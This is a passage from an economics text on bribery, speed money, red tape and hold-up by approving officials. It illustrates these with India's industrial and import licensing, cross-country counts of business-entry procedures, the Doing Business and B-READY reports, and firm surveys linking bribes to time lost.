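The size of a bribe also depends on whether one official's approval is final. Rose-Ackerman suggested giving police officers overlapping areas when they deal with illegal gambling or drugs. A dealer will not pay one officer much if another can later make an arrest or demand more money. The same should hold for a restaurant without a fire system if a second inspector can still close it after the first has taken a bribe.

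## Models of payment for speed and of hold-up after investment

Applicants like the building owners in New York pay for speed because waiting costs them money. They lose far more if they have already built something that is useless without the approval, so an approver who waits until it is built can ask for a larger sum.

### The case for speed money

Suppose two people apply for a permit on the same morning, and an official needs one day for each case. One applicant loses $900 for every day without the permit, and the other loses $100. If the official takes the $100 applicant first, that applicant loses $100 and the other, who waits two days, loses $1,800. In the opposite order, the losses are $900 and $200, so serving the $900 applicant first saves $800 in total.

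Suppose being served a day earlier is worth $900 to one applicant and $100 to another. The $900 applicant should go first, but may not if the official serves them in order of arrival. If the official sells the first place, that applicant will probably get it, because it is worth more to them. The bribe itself only moves money from the applicant to the official.

In the 1960s, several scholars argued that bribes could help poor countries with heavy regulation. Leff (1964) wrote in *Economic Development Through Bureaucratic Corruption* that if a government has made the wrong decision, "the course made possible by corruption may well be the better one" (quoted in Bardhan). Huntington thought that a rigid, over-centralised bureaucracy would hold back growth more if it was honest than if it was corrupt. His *Political Order in Changing Societies* (1968) gave the example of American railway, utility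 and industrial companies, which corrupted state legislatures and city councils in the 1870s and 1880s and "undoubtedly speeded the growth of the American economy."

Huntington had no estimate of how fast the economy would have grown without the bribes. Companies that can buy a legislature can also buy protection from competitors, which slows growth. Huntington added that more corruption was unlikely to help a country that already had a lot of it.

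The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 forbids American companies to bribe foreign officials, but as Bardhan notes, it does not rule out "grease payments" to speed up transactions. Congress widened this exception in 1988.

### A queue in which applicants bid for places

*An Equilibrium Queuing Model of Bribery* (Lui, 1985) models a queue in which many applicants choose their own bribes. They arrive at random, and each knows what a day of waiting costs them and how this cost varies among applicants. On arrival, before seeing how long the queue is, each applicant either leaves or pays a bribe, which they can't change later. Those who pay go ahead of everyone who has paid less.

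Let T be the average number of days the official needs for one case, r the share of the official's time that the cases take up, and s the share of applicants who pay more than a given applicant. If nobody leaves, that applicant can expect to get the permit after

T / (1 − r × s)² days.

If one person applies per day on average and a case takes 0.8 days, r is 0.8. The applicant who pays the most gets the permit after 0.8 days on average. An applicant whose payment is in the middle waits 2.2 days, and one who pays nothing waits 20 days. In an ordinary queue, everyone would wait 4 days on average, and bribes keep the overall average at 4 days while changing who waits longer.

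In equilibrium, applicants who lose more by waiting pay more, so the official serves them in the order that minimizes the total cost of waiting. Suppose waiting costs are spread evenly between $0 and $1,000 a day. The average applicant then loses $2,000 by waiting in the ordinary queue but only about $1,010 in the queue with bribes. Lui compared the two queues in an earlier draft, *An Equilibrium Queueing Model of Bribery* (1983), and found that the value of the approvals, minus the cost of waiting for them, is never lower with bribes.

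But this leaves out what the applicants pay. By Lui's formulas, an applicant who loses $500 a day pays a bribe of about $2,220 and still loses $1,110 by waiting. The total is $3,330, compared with $2,000 in the ordinary queue. Applicants who lose nothing by waiting and those who lose the full $1,000 a day break even, and everyone in between is worse off. On average, an applicant pays about $1,980 and saves $990 in waiting losses, so the official receives twice what society saves. Much of the money goes on staying ahead of others who also pay.

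### Slowing the queue to raise the price

The Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal objected in *Asian Drama* (1968) that officials who can sell speed may cause delays to sell more of it. He cited the Santhanam Committee, which the Indian government had appointed to study corruption. In the example with two applicants, an official who leaves both files untouched for two days to encourage bribes costs the pair $2,000, two and a half times what they could save by having their files handled in the right order.

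The official can gain a lot by threatening delay. Without the delay, the first place is worth at most $900 to the applicant who needs it most. If the official lets every unpaid file sit for two days, that applicant would pay up to $1,800 to avoid the wait, and the other would pay up to $200. If both pay at once, the delay never happens and they lose only money. But an official may have to let some files sit so that people believe the threat.

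Lui's aim was to find out whether Myrdal was right. Suppose that in the example with one applicant a day the permit is worth $4,000, and that the official can choose how fast to work:

| Average time per case | Applicants who stay in the queue | Bribes per day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 days | all | $227 |
| 0.8 days | all | $1,976 |
| 1 day | 80% | $1,581 |
| 1.6 days | 50% | $988 |

An official who works very fast can collect little in bribes, because the queue is short. One who works very slowly drives applicants away, starting with those who lose the most by waiting. The official earns the most at 0.8 days per case. An official who took 1.6 days per case before taking bribes would therefore speed up, the opposite of what Myrdal feared. But one who took half a day would slow down, and the average wait would rise from one day to four. Lui therefore showed only that Myrdal could be wrong, since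 the effect of bribes depends on how fast the official worked before.

Lui still thought it unlikely that officials would slow down. One argument was that work takes effort, so an official who gets nothing extra for it would do none, and bribes could only make things faster. This is hard to accept for any office where a supervisor would notice if no permits were issued. Lui's better argument is that an official may be able to charge everyone a fixed bribe to join the queue, on top of what they pay for a good place. Applicants will pay more to join a fast queue than a slow one. With the most profitable entry charge, the official in the example makes about $3,230 a day by taking half a day per case, but only $2,250 by taking 0.8 days. Slowing down may still be profitable for an official who can sell only places in the queue.

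Bardhan, drawing on work by Jens Andvig, points out that the model requires a lot of honesty from people who are breaking the law. It assumes that the official never sells the same place twice or goes back on a deal, and that applicants who fall behind do not come back with a better offer. Officials may also be better at delaying a case than at speeding it up, especially when a file has to pass several desks. Bardhan repeats a story about a high official in New Delhi who told a friend that he might not be able to move a file faster, but could stop one immediately.

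Officials can also adjust the delay to each applicant. Kaufmann and Wei (1999), in *Does "Grease Money" Speed Up the Wheels of Commerce?*, model an official who decides how much trouble to make for each firm. A bribe reduces the trouble, but each extra dollar reduces it by less. The official threatens each firm with the most trouble it would tolerate before leaving. For example, the official might threaten a firm that could easily move elsewhere with 30 days of inspections a year, and one that depends on a local mine with 100. The second firm pays more and may still end up with 50 days, compared with 20 for the first. Paying saves each firm time, but firms that pay more also lose more time than other firms. Kaufmann and Wei found this pattern across firms in surveys.

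According to *The Pitfalls of a Partially Honest Bureaucracy*, adding honest officials does not always make a permit system more efficient. When applicants can apply again, dishonest officials may delay permits or give them to the wrong people to raise their income from bribes.

### Red tape under a well-meaning government

In Myrdal's account, officials create delay because nobody stops them. Banerjee's *A Theory of Misgovernance* (1997) shows that red tape can also arise because a government is trying to help people. In this model, the government cares about the public, but the official who deals with applicants cares only about money.

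Suppose 140 patients need an operation and a public hospital can treat 100 of them. The operation is urgent for 60 patients and worth $10,000 to each of them. It is worth $4,000 to each of the other 80. Nobody can raise more than $3,000. The official who hands out the places can set prices and keep the money, but cannot tell which patients are urgent. The government wants all the urgent patients treated. It checks a sample of patients afterwards and fines the official heavily if too many places went to non-urgent patients.

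1. The official would like to charge everybody $3,000, which brings in $300,000.
2. If patients who say they are urgent are certain of a place and the rest share the remaining 40, a non-urgent patient who tells the truth has a 50% chance of an operation worth $1,000 more than its price. The truth is worth $500 and a lie is worth $1,000, so everyone lies.
3. The official therefore makes everyone who claims to be urgent go through forms and waiting that cost them $500 worth of trouble. Non-urgent patients no longer gain by lying, and urgent ones still find it worthwhile to go through with it.
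4. All 60 urgent patients get treated, but together they waste $30,000 worth of time.

The official could have avoided the waste by charging non-urgent patients only $2,000. Their 50% chance would then be worth $1,000, as much as lying. But this would reduce the official's income by $40,000, while the red tape costs the official almost nothing.

If the government cared only about money, it would let the official sell the places to anyone at $3,000 and take a share. There would be no red tape, but only about 43 of the urgent patients would be treated. Giving 17 places to people with less urgent needs would lose about $103,000 in benefit, more than three times the cost of the red tape. Banerjee therefore regards a lot of red tape as a sign that somebody in the government cares about the public, but also that officials are making money. This conclusion partly assumes that a greedy government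 can collect its share without distorting what the official does.

The official would also create no red tape if patients could pay $4,000 or more, because he could then separate them by price alone. If they could pay only $1,000, the red tape would have to cost each urgent patient $1,500. Banerjee therefore expects the most red tape in offices that serve poor people or hand out very scarce goods. The government might limit what officials can charge to give them less reason to create red tape. Officials who break the limit are then corrupt, and the government cannot catch them all.

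The forms in this model serve only to discourage lying, but an office often learns something useful from real paperwork, such as whether a patient is sick. Guriev's *Red Tape and Corruption* studies red tape that takes up applicants' time but also provides information about them, so a government would want some of it. A corrupt official may then take bribes to let people skip it.

### Bargaining after the money is spent

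A delay costs more when the applicant has already spent money on the project. Suppose a company can build a plant for $100 million. The plant will be worth $150 million if it is approved, and otherwise the company can sell it as scrap for $40 million.

If the company bargains with a corrupt approver before building, the two sides are dividing a gain of $50 million. If they split it evenly, the company pays $25 million, builds the plant and makes a profit of $25 million. If they bargain after the plant is finished, refusal would reduce its value from $150 million to $40 million, so $110 million is at stake. An even split gives the approver $55 million and leaves the company with $95 million, which is less than the plant cost. A company that expects this will not build, and the approver will get nothing.

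Economists call this problem hold-up. The company would still build if the approver took less than about 45% of the $110 million, because it would then recover more than $100 million. An approver who could commit to taking only 40% would get $44 million, but the company has little reason to believe the approver would keep such a promise once the money is spent. The problem is smaller if the company can reuse or resell what it buys. If it could sell the plant for $80 million instead of $40 million, an even split would cost it $35 million, leaving a profit of $15 million.

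Most of the theory of hold-up comes from work on contracts between private firms. In 1978, Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian gave the example of a printing press whose owner leases it to a publisher for $5,500 a day, when the next-best customer would pay only $3,500. Once the press is in place, the publisher can demand a discount of up to $2,000 a day, and the owner does better to accept than to move the press. They argued that firms often merge to avoid this problem. Oliver Williamson used the term "fundamental transformation" for the shift from having many possible partners before a deal to depending on one after it begins. For example, a company that could have built its plant in any of 20 towns depends on the officials of the town it chose once the plant is built.

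Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued in 1986 that no contract can cover everything that might happen. The owner of an asset decides what to do with it in the cases the contract leaves out, and people who expect somebody else to make those decisions will invest less. An approver has similar control over an applicant's plant without having paid for any of it. The applicant cannot remove that control by buying the permit office, but an official with a secret share in the business would have a reason to let it open.

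Governments can hold up investors without anybody taking a bribe. In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), Raymond Vernon called the agreements that foreign mining and oil companies made with host countries an "obsolescing bargain". A country with unproven deposits would offer generous terms to attract a company. Once the company had paid for the mine or the wells and found that they were profitable, the government no longer needed to be generous, so it would raise taxes or demand a share. A company that expects this will be just as reluctant to build as one that expects demands for bribes, even though the money may go to schools rather than to an official.

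Economists disagree about how often hold-up happens between firms. Klein and colleagues' best-known case was General Motors' purchase of Fisher Body, its supplier of car bodies. In 2000 Ronald Coase and others reexamined the historical record and argued that Fisher had not held up General Motors. The hold-up model's arithmetic is sound, but people who foresee hold-up may find ways to avoid it. Investors who decide not to build because they fear hold-up also leave little evidence.

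### How a deadline helps the approver

Suppose the company with the finished plant can appeal to a court, and the appeal would take six months and cost $20 million in fees and lost sales. If the company is sure to win, an approver who refuses can do only $20 million of damage. If the two split that amount evenly, the company pays the approver $10 million to avoid the appeal.

Now suppose the company has promised to start deliveries in two months, and the plant will be worth only its scrap value if it misses the date. The court would rule too late, so the full $110 million is at stake again and the price goes back up to $55 million. An approver who knows about the deadline can bring this about by not answering letters until four months are left, when an appeal can no longer finish in time.

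The approver may do even better by waiting until the last afternoon. If there is time for only one offer and the approver makes it, the company would do better to pay almost the whole $110 million than to refuse and be left with $40 million. But if the company makes the last offer, it can offer very little, since the approver gets nothing once the date has passed. The approver usually has the advantage, because it has other applicants and would lose little if this one dropped out. Truck drivers at Indonesian checkpoints likewise paid more towards the end of a trip.

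### Remedies and their weaknesses

The simplest remedy is to get approval before spending the money. In the plant example, this lowers the price from $55 million to $25 million, and the company builds the plant. But an office that approves plans first, like New York's fire bureau, still has to inspect the finished work, after the owner has spent the money. Limiting inspectors to checking for departures from the approved plans reduces what they can threaten, but it also stops them from acting on a danger the plan reviewer missed.

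Early approval must also remain in force after the company has built. A company that has paid a bribe cannot sue if the official demands another. Bardhan cites a saying about Manuel Noriega, Panama's military ruler, that he could not be bought, only rented. If the company pays $25 million before building and another $55 million afterwards, it is left with $70 million from a plant that cost $100 million. It will not build if it expects the second demand, even though the first approval came in time.

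A government can also sell speed openly, as the United States does with passports. If an office charges $500 for next-day service, the applicant who loses $900 a day will pay and the one who loses $100 will not. The official then has less to sell, and the money goes to the public. Lui suggested that the queue model could serve as a legal auction for places in line. A single fee sorts people less precisely than an auction, since it would put applicants who lose $600 and $900 a day in the same fast queue.

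Lui noted that an official who does not keep the payments for speed may have no reason to work faster. If the office keeps them, it has the same reason as Myrdal's corrupt officials to slow down ordinary service. Once ordinary service takes six days longer than fast service, even the applicant who loses $100 a day will pay the $500 for speed. A government that charges for speed therefore needs to set a time limit for ordinary cases and check that the office meets it. Fees also favour people with money, who are not always the people who most need a quick answer. UNDP accepts that auctions make sense for import quotas, but not for benefits meant for the poor.

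Approval by default takes away officials' power to delay by letting the applicant go ahead if the office does not answer within a fixed time. In the United States, a company may generally begin testing a new drug on people 30 days after the Food and Drug Administration receives its application, unless the agency puts the study on hold. The European Union's Services Directive of 2006 made approval by default the general rule for many service businesses, with exceptions where the public interest justifies them. Under such rules, an official who wants to block a project must refuse it openly, which gives the applicant a decision to appeal.

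Officials can still take bribes to approve applications before the time limit, and they can restart the clock by declaring an application incomplete. Banerjee describes officials who demand forms in many copies and then reject them for small errors. Default approval lets through cases that nobody has checked. Suppose 1,000 restaurants apply, the office has time to review 800, and 5% of the applications are unsafe. With default approval, about 10 unsafe restaurants open among the 200 that nobody reviewed. Without it, about 190 safe ones stay closed until somebody reviews them. Whether default approval is worthwhile depends on how much harm an unsafe restaurant does. Default approval also makes it easy for a corrupt official to help an unqualified applicant, because the official can pretend to lose the file until the time runs out and never has to sign a false approval that could be used as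 evidence.

Repeated dealings can restrain an approver without any new rule. Suppose a company would build one plant a year and pay an official $25 million before each. If the official demands another $55 million after a plant is finished, the company builds no more. The extra $55 million equals 2.2 ordinary payments, so, ignoring interest, the official does better to keep the bargain if at least three more plants are likely.

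Repeated dealings give an investor little protection if the official expects to leave soon. Governments move officials often to stop them from getting too close to applicants, but Bardhan warns that this may encourage officials to take as much as possible while they can. In one part of South India, an irrigation engineer might pay up to 14 times his annual salary for a two-year posting, and would then have two years to earn it back. Repeated dealings also don't protect an investor who builds only once, unless others hear how the official behaved. Trust between an approver and a regular customer can make collusive bribes safer, because each can count on the other to deliver and keep quiet.

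## The record of industrial and import licensing in India

The Indian importers and factory owners in Krueger's paper were responding to controls that the government had built up since the early 1950s. The Industries (Development and Regulation) Act, passed in 1951 and in force from May 1952, let the central government decide which private factories could open and what they could make. Indians came to call industrial and import licensing together the Licence Raj. The government wanted to steer scarce materials and foreign currency towards its five-year plans, protect small firms, and stop a few rich families from dominating industry.

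### What needed a licence, and who had to agree

In the industries that the Act covered, a private firm needed a licence to open a factory, move it, expand it substantially or make a new product. The Estimates Committee of India's parliament reviewed these rules in *Industrial Licensing* (1972). A bicycle manufacturer needed a new licence to make sewing machines even if it already had all the equipment. From 1960, firms with fewer than 100 workers and no more than 1 million rupees of fixed assets (about $210,000) were exempt.

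An owner needed several approvals besides the industrial licence. *Final Report of the Industries Development Procedures Committee*, from the 1991 Project, an online archive on India's economic reforms, lists the steps in the early 1960s. The Ministry of Industry first issued a letter of intent. The owner then needed a licence to import machinery, the ministry's approval of those imports, and a committee's consent to any foreign partner. The owner next needed approvals to raise capital and import raw materials, and received the industrial licence last. These approvals were complementary, so by Shleifer and Vishny's model the total bribe should have been high if each office set its own price. Nobody seems to have recorded what firms paid at each step.

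Applicants for an industrial licence had to supply at least ten spare copies of the form. A section of the ministry sent these to about ten offices, including the Planning Commission, the finance ministry and the state government. The offices had three weeks to comment. A summary then went to the Licensing Committee, which included representatives of several ministries. The rules required the government to decide within three months.

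The Estimates Committee checked 50 applications that had gone through the Licensing Committee and ended in a licence or letter of intent in one week of May 1971. Only 3 had reached the Licensing Committee within three months, and 23 had taken more than six. The sample leaves out applications that were stuck, since all 50 had succeeded. In November 1971 there were 3,104 applications pending, and 933 of them had been pending for over a year.

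Many of these delays had ordinary causes, although long delays do let officials charge bribes for faster decisions. In 11 of 12 cases that the parliamentarians studied, clerks took one to two weeks to register the application and send out the copies, which should have taken three days. About 120 applications to make nylon were waiting for the government to settle its policy. The parliamentarians also had the impression that many officers put off decisions because they feared that even an honest decision might lead to endless inquiries later. If so, checking officials more closely for corruption may have slowed them down.

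### "Essential" imports that nobody in India made

Every six months, India's finance ministry estimated how much foreign currency the country would have. Food, fertilizer, oil and defence usually came first, and officials divided the rest among government enterprises and private firms. *Import Control Policy* (Bhagwati and Srinivasan, 1975) describes this process, drawing on a longer study, *India: Planning for Industrialization* (Bhagwati and Desai, 1970).

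To import a part, a firm needed one agency to certify that the part was essential to production and another to confirm that no Indian firm made it. The second agency did not consider price or quality. For example, if a pump maker could buy a good valve abroad for $20 and an Indian firm made a worse one for $50, the agency would refuse the import unless the pump maker could show that the Indian valve was unobtainable. An Indian manufacturer could therefore get protection from foreign competition just by telling the agency what it made.

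Officials were supposed to allocate licences to the most important uses, but every industry claimed to be important, and the main technical agency had poor information about the more than 5,000 firms on its books. Officials therefore mostly gave firms "fair" shares based on their capacity, workforce or past imports. Firms could not legally sell their licences or the goods they imported, so an efficient firm could not legally buy an inefficient firm's share. Many firms sold them illegally, and Bhagwati and Srinivasan thought this black market often made the economy more efficient.

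During most of the 1960s, importers could often sell goods for about twice what it cost to bring them in, a bigger gain than Krueger assumed in her estimate of India's rents. The devaluation of June 1966 raised the rupee price importers paid for a dollar by more than half, but the final prices of many goods rose little over the next three months. Manufacturers had apparently already been charging what buyers would pay and keeping the difference. Foreign aid and a recession later made it harder to compare prices before and after the devaluation.

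Some of the money went to officials. Bhagwati and Srinivasan report that files moved up through an office and often stopped until the applicant paid a junior clerk. Newcomers and honest applicants often did not pay at once, so their files waited. Myrdal had warned about this pattern, but Bhagwati and Srinivasan had no figures for it. They tried to detect false invoices by comparing India's trade records with those of its partners, but the method did not work.

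The government had already heard similar complaints from the Santhanam Committee, which Myrdal cited. K. Santhanam, a member of parliament, chaired it from 1962, and it reported in 1964 that civil servants' discretionary powers led to harassment and corruption, according to the Capacity Building Commission's *Santhanam Committee*. The report described speed money as fairly common in the granting of licences and permits. Most people who paid it were seeking faster handling of lawful requests, and some staff had reportedly made a habit of doing nothing until they were paid. The committee based these findings on accounts it had heard and did not count payments. The government had also excluded ministers from the inquiry, so the report could not show whether any of the money reached them.

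### Licences that kept rivals out

In 1966 the Planning Commission asked R. K. Hazari, an economist at the University of Bombay, to study who had been getting industrial licences. In *Industrial Planning and Licensing Policy*, Hazari (1966) paid particular attention to the Birlas, a family business group with more than 300 companies. From 1957 to mid-1966 they made 938 applications, a total that counts some more than once, and the Licensing Committee approved 375. They applied to make almost everything that Indian industry could produce except basic steel and electric power.

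A licence could be valuable even if the owner never built the factory. The Planning Commission set a target for each product, and officials usually issued licences for 10% to 25% more than that. Once they had licensed enough capacity, whether or not anyone had built it, they could put the product on a rejection list and turn away new applicants without consulting the Licensing Committee.

Suppose the target for a chemical is 100,000 tons a year. A business house already makes 30,000 tons and gets licences for another 50,000, but builds nothing. Other firms get licences for 40,000 tons and build all of it. Licensed capacity is now 120,000 tons, so officials reject newcomers, although the country can make only 70,000. The shortage lets the house charge more for the 30,000 tons it already sells.

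Getting licences this way cost far less than building the idle factories in Krueger's model. One Birla company, Manjushree Industries, had a share capital of 5,000 rupees, or about $1,000, and almost no other assets. It held licences or letters of intent for acrylic fibre, bamboo pulp, steel castings and cotton spinning. Another Birla company had a licence to make explosives but could not raise the money, and proposed transferring the licence to a tea company under the same management.

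The Licensing Committee approved 209 Birla projects that needed imported machinery but had apparently not received approval to import it. Hazari guessed that the group failed to follow up about half its licences, but called this a guess for "a rash mood". The records were incomplete, and 119 other Birla projects had received import approval without appearing in the Licensing Committee's papers.

Hazari concluded that the Birlas tended to use up the capacity available for licensing, but left open whether this had kept competitors out. Hazari's final report (1967) did not settle the question either. Settling it would have required finding firms that officials had turned away and checking whether those firms could have built their factories.

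The figures also give little sign that the Birlas got their licences through favouritism. In 1960 they made 8.7% of private applications and received 7.9% of the approvals, although their share of the investment approved was somewhat larger than their share of the investment applied for. Large and medium business groups together had an advantage in 1959, when they made 20% of private applications and received 28% of approvals. By 1964–66 the shares were 29% and 30%. The groups may have gained mainly by applying so often, since each application needed staff, contacts in Delhi and patience, and a rejected one could stay on the waiting list ahead of new applicants. Bribes would not appear in the committee papers that Hazari used, so the report cannot show whether there were any.

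A later, harsher official inquiry under Subimal Dutt found that officials had colluded with big business houses to give them several licences in the same industry, according to The 1991 Project's *Report of the Industrial Licensing Policy Enquiry Committee*. A critic replied in *Analysis of Dutt Committee* (1969) that at least two ministers had approved every licensing decision, which would mean that the government had set up an inquiry into its own ministers' decisions.

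The government responded by tightening some controls and loosening others. Between 1966 and 1968 it had freed more than 40 industries from licensing, mostly ones that needed few imports. In 1970 it brought them back under licensing to keep a closer watch on the big business houses, which now had to apply for projects of any size. Most smaller firms no longer needed a licence for projects of up to 10 million rupees, ten times the 1960 limit. The government also suspended its lists of banned products in 1970 and abolished them the next year. Ending the lists probably did more to curb unused licences than any investigation, because an unused licence keeps nobody out if officials will issue another one.

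### The end of most licences in 1985 and 1991

In 1985 the government freed about a third of manufacturing industries from licensing. In July 1991, during a financial crisis, it abolished industrial licensing for all but 18 groups of products and stopped requiring large companies to get separate approval for new investments. It also devalued the rupee, began cutting tariffs and ended import licensing for most machinery and raw materials. Licensing of most consumer imports lasted another decade.

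The government ended licensing in some industries before others, which let economists study what happened when approvers lost their power. Aghion, Burgess, Redding and Zilibotti (2008), in *The Unequal Effects of Liberalization*, compared industries freed from licensing with those still licensed in 16 states from 1980 to 1997, and tested whether the difference depended on a state's labour laws. India's states can amend the national law on industrial disputes, and some had changed it in favour of workers and others in favour of employers.

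Aghion and colleagues found that output grew faster after delicensing in states that favoured employers. To take invented numbers, suppose freed industries grow 12 percentage points faster than licensed ones in a state that favours employers, but only 2 points faster in a state that favours workers. Both states lost the same licences at the same time, so the 10-point gap must come from something that differs between them. A firm that no longer needs permission to expand may still hesitate if it will find it hard to dismiss workers when sales fall. But states that favour employers may also differ in other ways, such as having better roads or more reliable power, which could explain some of the gap.

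Chari (2011), in *Identifying the Aggregate Productivity Effects of Entry and Size Restrictions*, studied efficiency instead of output. Licensing had kept new firms out and stopped good firms from growing, so more of the country's workers and machines were left in poorly run factories. Chari found that manufacturing became more productive once the government relaxed these limits.

Neither study measures bribery. When an industry no longer needs licences, its firms stop paying for them, but they also stop waiting, face new competitors and can choose their own size. Each of these changes can raise output and productivity, and they happened together. In 1991 imports also became cheaper and easier to get. Isolating the effect of corruption would require a reform that ended the bribes but kept the limits on entry and size, and India never tried one.

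The size of the gains also gives some reason to doubt the largest estimates of what the system cost. Rajan (1988), in *Entrepreneurship and Rent Seeking in India*, cites a calculation that rent-seeking over all of India's controls, including those on credit, prices and labour, wasted 35% to 40% of national product each year. If the licences had caused most of that waste, national income should have jumped after 1991, but it grew steadily. This does not refute the estimate, because many controls remained and workers and machines take time to move.

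Other countries had similar controls with better results. Bhagwati and Krueger (1973), in *Exchange Control, Liberalization, and Economic Development*, drew on studies of ten countries and found that South Korea's government also used import quotas, high tariffs and detailed targets. But it favoured exporters when it gave out import licences, and exporters had to compete abroad on price and quality. An Indian firm with a licence could often sell poor goods at home without competition. The damage therefore depended on what firms had to do to get a licence, as well as on how many they needed.

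### The permits that remain

Indian firms still need central licences to make a few products, such as industrial explosives and defence equipment. They deal far more often with permits for land, construction, pollution and employment, many of which come from state or city governments. The central government also kept control of some scarce resources, including telecom licences.

In her February 2025 budget speech, Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman announced a high-level committee to review all licences, certifications and permissions outside the financial sector and make recommendations within a year. In August 2025 the government introduced a bill to remove criminal penalties from 288 provisions of central laws. Removing criminal penalties does not abolish any permits, but it gives inspectors less to threaten business owners with, and so reduces what owners would pay to avoid trouble.

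On 21 November 2025, the Labour Ministry announced that four new labour codes were in force. Factories with 100 or more workers had needed government permission to lay off workers or close, and the codes raised that threshold to 300. The owner of a failing factory with 400 workers must still ask for permission, and loses money every week until the government answers.

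## Country comparisons and firm surveys of procedures, delay and bribes

In 1999, eight years after India ended most industrial licensing, starting an ordinary company there still took 10 procedures and at least 77 business days, compared with two procedures and two days in Canada. *The Regulation of Entry* (Djankov, La Porta and colleagues, 2002) counted the procedures in 85 countries and tested whether countries that required more of them had more corruption, or better products and cleaner water.

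The idea came from Peru, where in 1983 researchers working for the economist Hernando de Soto went through every legal step to open a garment factory with one employee on the outskirts of Lima. The process took 289 days and cost $1,231, about three years of wages, according to a later survey also called *The Regulation of Entry*.

Djankov and colleagues used each country's laws to list what a founder had to do before opening the same hypothetical firm. The firm was a limited company in the largest city, owned by nationals, with 5 to 50 employees, rented premises, no foreign trade and no need for industry-specific permits. They commissioned a report from a local law firm in each country to check the list. They counted a step if the founder had to deal with somebody outside the company. In Bulgaria, for example, they counted getting the registration certificate and paying for it at a bank as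 two steps. They estimated the time required by assuming that no official causes a delay or takes a bribe.

| Country | Procedures | Business days | Official cost, as a share of yearly income per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 2 | 2 | 1.5% |
| New Zealand | 3 | 3 | 0.5% |
| India | 10 | 77 | 58% |
| France | 15 | 53 | 14% |
| Italy | 16 | 62 | 20% |
| Mozambique | 19 | 149 | 111% |
| Dominican Republic | 21 | 80 | 463% |
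| Average of all 85 | 10.5 | 47 | 47% |

A French founder needed proof of a clean criminal record, a certificate of marital status and, to work from home, the mayor's permission. Founders' actual experience could be quite different from the official count. In Georgia, the legal route took 69 business days, the figure used in the study's table, and cost $375, but a founder could pay an advisory firm $610 to have everything done in three days.

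### Protection or tolls

Djankov and colleagues used these numbers to test two theories of regulation. In the public interest theory, which they trace to the economist Arthur Pigou, a government checks new firms to keep out those that would sell bad products or pollute, so countries with more checks should have better products and healthier people. In the tollbooth theory, politicians and officials create the steps to charge for letting people through, so countries with more steps should have more corruption.

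The corruption scores came from Transparency International's index, which rated 78 of the countries from 1 (most corrupt) to 10 (least corrupt). At the same level of income, a country with half as many procedures scored about 1.3 points better. Before adjusting for income, the gap was 2.2 points, so a good part of the raw difference arose because rich countries have both fewer procedures and less corruption.

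The findings gave little support to the public interest theory. Countries with more procedures had fewer international quality certificates per person, and they had no less water pollution and no fewer deaths from accidental poisoning. They also had more people working in the unofficial economy, where firms escape most of the rules. In countries with twice as many procedures, the unofficial share of employment was about 10 percentage points higher.

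These results are weaker evidence against protective rules than they look. Of the 10.5 procedures in the average country, only about 0.5 concerned health, safety or the environment. Most of the rest were registrations, notarisations and tax filings, which are unlikely to prevent poisonings. We therefore cannot learn from the study whether a check like the New York fire bureau's makes buildings safer.

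At the same income, countries with twice as many procedures for registering a company also had about twice as many deaths from intestinal infections. The procedures do not cause these infections, so the countries must have differed in other ways, such as sanitation or the general competence of the government. The comparison seems to leave out these differences, which could also explain some of the corruption.

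Countries with many procedures might have worse problems to solve, so Djankov and colleagues adjusted for press freedom and the quality of courts. The extra procedures still showed no benefits. The researchers also checked whether governments that answer to voters require more procedures, as they should if procedures protect the public. On five of six political measures, such governments required fewer, even after adjusting for income. The researchers took this as support for the tollbooth theory.

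Legal history predicted the number of procedures better than any of the political measures did. Countries whose commercial law derives from the French code had about twice as many procedures as those with English-based law, again at the same income. Many officials therefore inherited the procedures they administer. They may use them to collect bribes, but it is hard to argue that they created them for that purpose.

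A well-meaning government might also accept some corruption in order to sort applicants, as in Banerjee's model of the hospital. Or its officials might have abused rules it copied from rich countries. But the link between procedures and corruption was weaker in poor countries, and it should be stronger there if copying were the main problem. In the poorer half of the sample, countries with half as many procedures scored only about 0.5 points better on corruption, and the official waiting time had no clear relation to corruption.

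### From Doing Business to Business Ready

The World Bank turned the count into an annual report, *Doing Business*, which first appeared in 2003. It added other topics, such as construction permits, electricity and taxes, and its last edition ranked 190 economies. Governments changed laws to move up the ranking, and some apparently moved up by other means. In 2020 the Bank found irregularities in the data for four countries, including China and Saudi Arabia. In 2021 WilmerHale, a law firm the Bank had hired to investigate, reported that senior Bank officials had pressed staff to improve China's position in the 2018 edition, where it came 78th instead of 85th. Kristalina Georgieva, who was the Bank's chief executive when that edition was prepared, denied doing anything improper. The Bank ended *Doing Business* in September 2021.

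Even with honestly handled data, a ranking based on formal rules could misrepresent how long firms waited. Hallward-Driemeier, Khun-Jush and Pritchett compared the official times in *Doing Business* with what firms in Africa said about their own applications. The official time for a procedure did not help predict how long it took. The gap was wider where the rules were more burdensome, and firms there often made deals with officials instead of following the rules.

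The Bank's replacement, Business Ready, is meant to measure both. Lawder's *World Bank launches new business climate survey with Hungary, Estonia, Singapore* reports that the first edition covered 50 economies, with a different leader in each of three categories. The categories are the quality of the rules, the public services that help firms comply, and how efficiently the two work together in practice. The World Bank's *B-READY 2024 report* (2024) divides these categories into ten topics, from starting a business to insolvency.

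The World Bank's *Business Ready (B-READY) 2025* (2025), the second edition, is an interim report on 101 economies. It came out on 29 December 2025, and the World Bank planned a full edition for 2026. Macedonia2025's *Business Ready (B-READY) 2025* reports that the average score for efficiency was 10% lower than the score for the rules. The World Bank's *B-READY 2025 data* shows that public services and transparency lag far behind the rules for property registration, building permits and environmental requirements, so a country with good permit laws can evidently still have a permit office that is hard to deal with.

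### Do firms that pay bribes lose less time?

If bribes speed things up, firms that pay more in bribes should spend less time dealing with officials. Kaufmann and Wei tested this using three surveys from the mid-1990s. Two, by the World Economic Forum, covered about 2,800 firms in 58 countries and 1,500 firms in 48. The third, by the World Bank, covered nearly 3,900 firms in 73 countries.

In the World Bank survey, firms estimated the share of senior managers' time spent negotiating with officials over laws and regulations. They also rated how often firms in their line of business had to make irregular payments, on a six-point scale from "never" to "always". Within the same country, firms that rated these payments one point more frequent reported spending about 2 percentage points more of their senior managers' time on such negotiations. The difference between "never" and "always" was about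 10 percentage points, or half a day in a five-day week.

The World Economic Forum surveys gave similar results. Firms that reported more bribery also complained more about the cost of capital, although one might expect bribes to buy access to cheap loans. In East Asia, where some writers had thought bribery did less harm, the link between bribes and lost time was at least as strong as elsewhere.

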